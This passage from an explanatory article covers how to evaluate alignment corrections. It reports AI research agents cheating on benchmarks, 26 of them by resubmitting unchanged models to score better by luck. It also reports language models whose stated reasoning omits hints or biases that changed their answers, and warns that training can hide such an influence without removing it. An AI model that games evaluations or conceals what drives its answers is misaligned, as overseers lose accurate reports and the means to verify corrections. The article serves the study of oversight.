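Twenty-eight people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years also contributed 30 ideas to the study. Each had up to eight hours to design a method, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours, their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

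Chen and colleagues do not treat the agents' and people's scores as directly comparable, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. An agent could see that a method had failed on one benchmark and fix it, whereas a person's idea with the same fault scored zero. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. The researchers conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

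A separate experiment was closer to a controlled comparison. Thirty searches started from a human idea and 30 let the agents choose where to start. Both groups worked on the same failures and models and reached similar scores, which suggests the starting idea mattered little. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read earlier research by people.

The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported. A human developer who reruns an evaluation until it passes introduces the same error, so the results should include the number of attempts.

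All of this applies to failures that benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard for people to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then be confident in a correction that had failed. In a small example of this problem, the GPT-4o update got good results on tests that did not cover its failure, although people rather than automated agents ran that evaluation.

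### Do the model's stated reasons show that it changed?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer who judges a correction by reading this reasoning may be misled because, like a heat map, it can seem plausible and still leave out what influenced the answer.

A common test adds a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that puts a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, where B is not the model's original answer. The evaluator keeps only the cases in which the model switches to B, and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

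$$\text{naming rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning names the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 120 of 1,000 questions and its responses name the hint in 48 of those cases, a naming rate of 40%. Some models also change their answers when rerun, so the evaluator should repeat the questions without the hint. If 20 answers move to the same option anyway, the hint caused only about 100 of the switches.

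*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so studies do not support one rate of faithfulness for all models. One earlier study it cites found that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, but it used only hints about what the user believed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even such models sometimes justify an answer without disclosing a bias behind it, including on ordinary questions without artificial hints.

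*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the naming rate measures the wrong thing, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. A more direct test is to change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the model probably did not depend on it.

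The main danger of a correction is that the model stops mentioning an influence that still affects it. Suppose a developer trains the model in the example to ignore other people's opinions. Afterwards it switches its answer on 60 questions instead of 120, and mentions the hint in 6 of those cases instead of 48. The number of switches has fallen by only half, while the share in which the model mentions the hint has dropped from 40% to 10%. Someone who read only the reasoning would see 88% fewer mentions and think the problem had almost gone.

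A change in the reasons a model gives is weak evidence that a correction worked unless the model's behaviour has changed as well. If the reasoning still cites the unwanted influence, that is a good reason to keep testing, but its omission is much weaker evidence that the influence is gone. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint determined a particular answer. The model mentions hints in 40% of the cases where they determine its answer, and never mentions one that had no effect. Reasoning that omits the hint then lowers the probability from 50% to 38%. If the correction also trained the model not to mention hints, the omission barely changes the probability.
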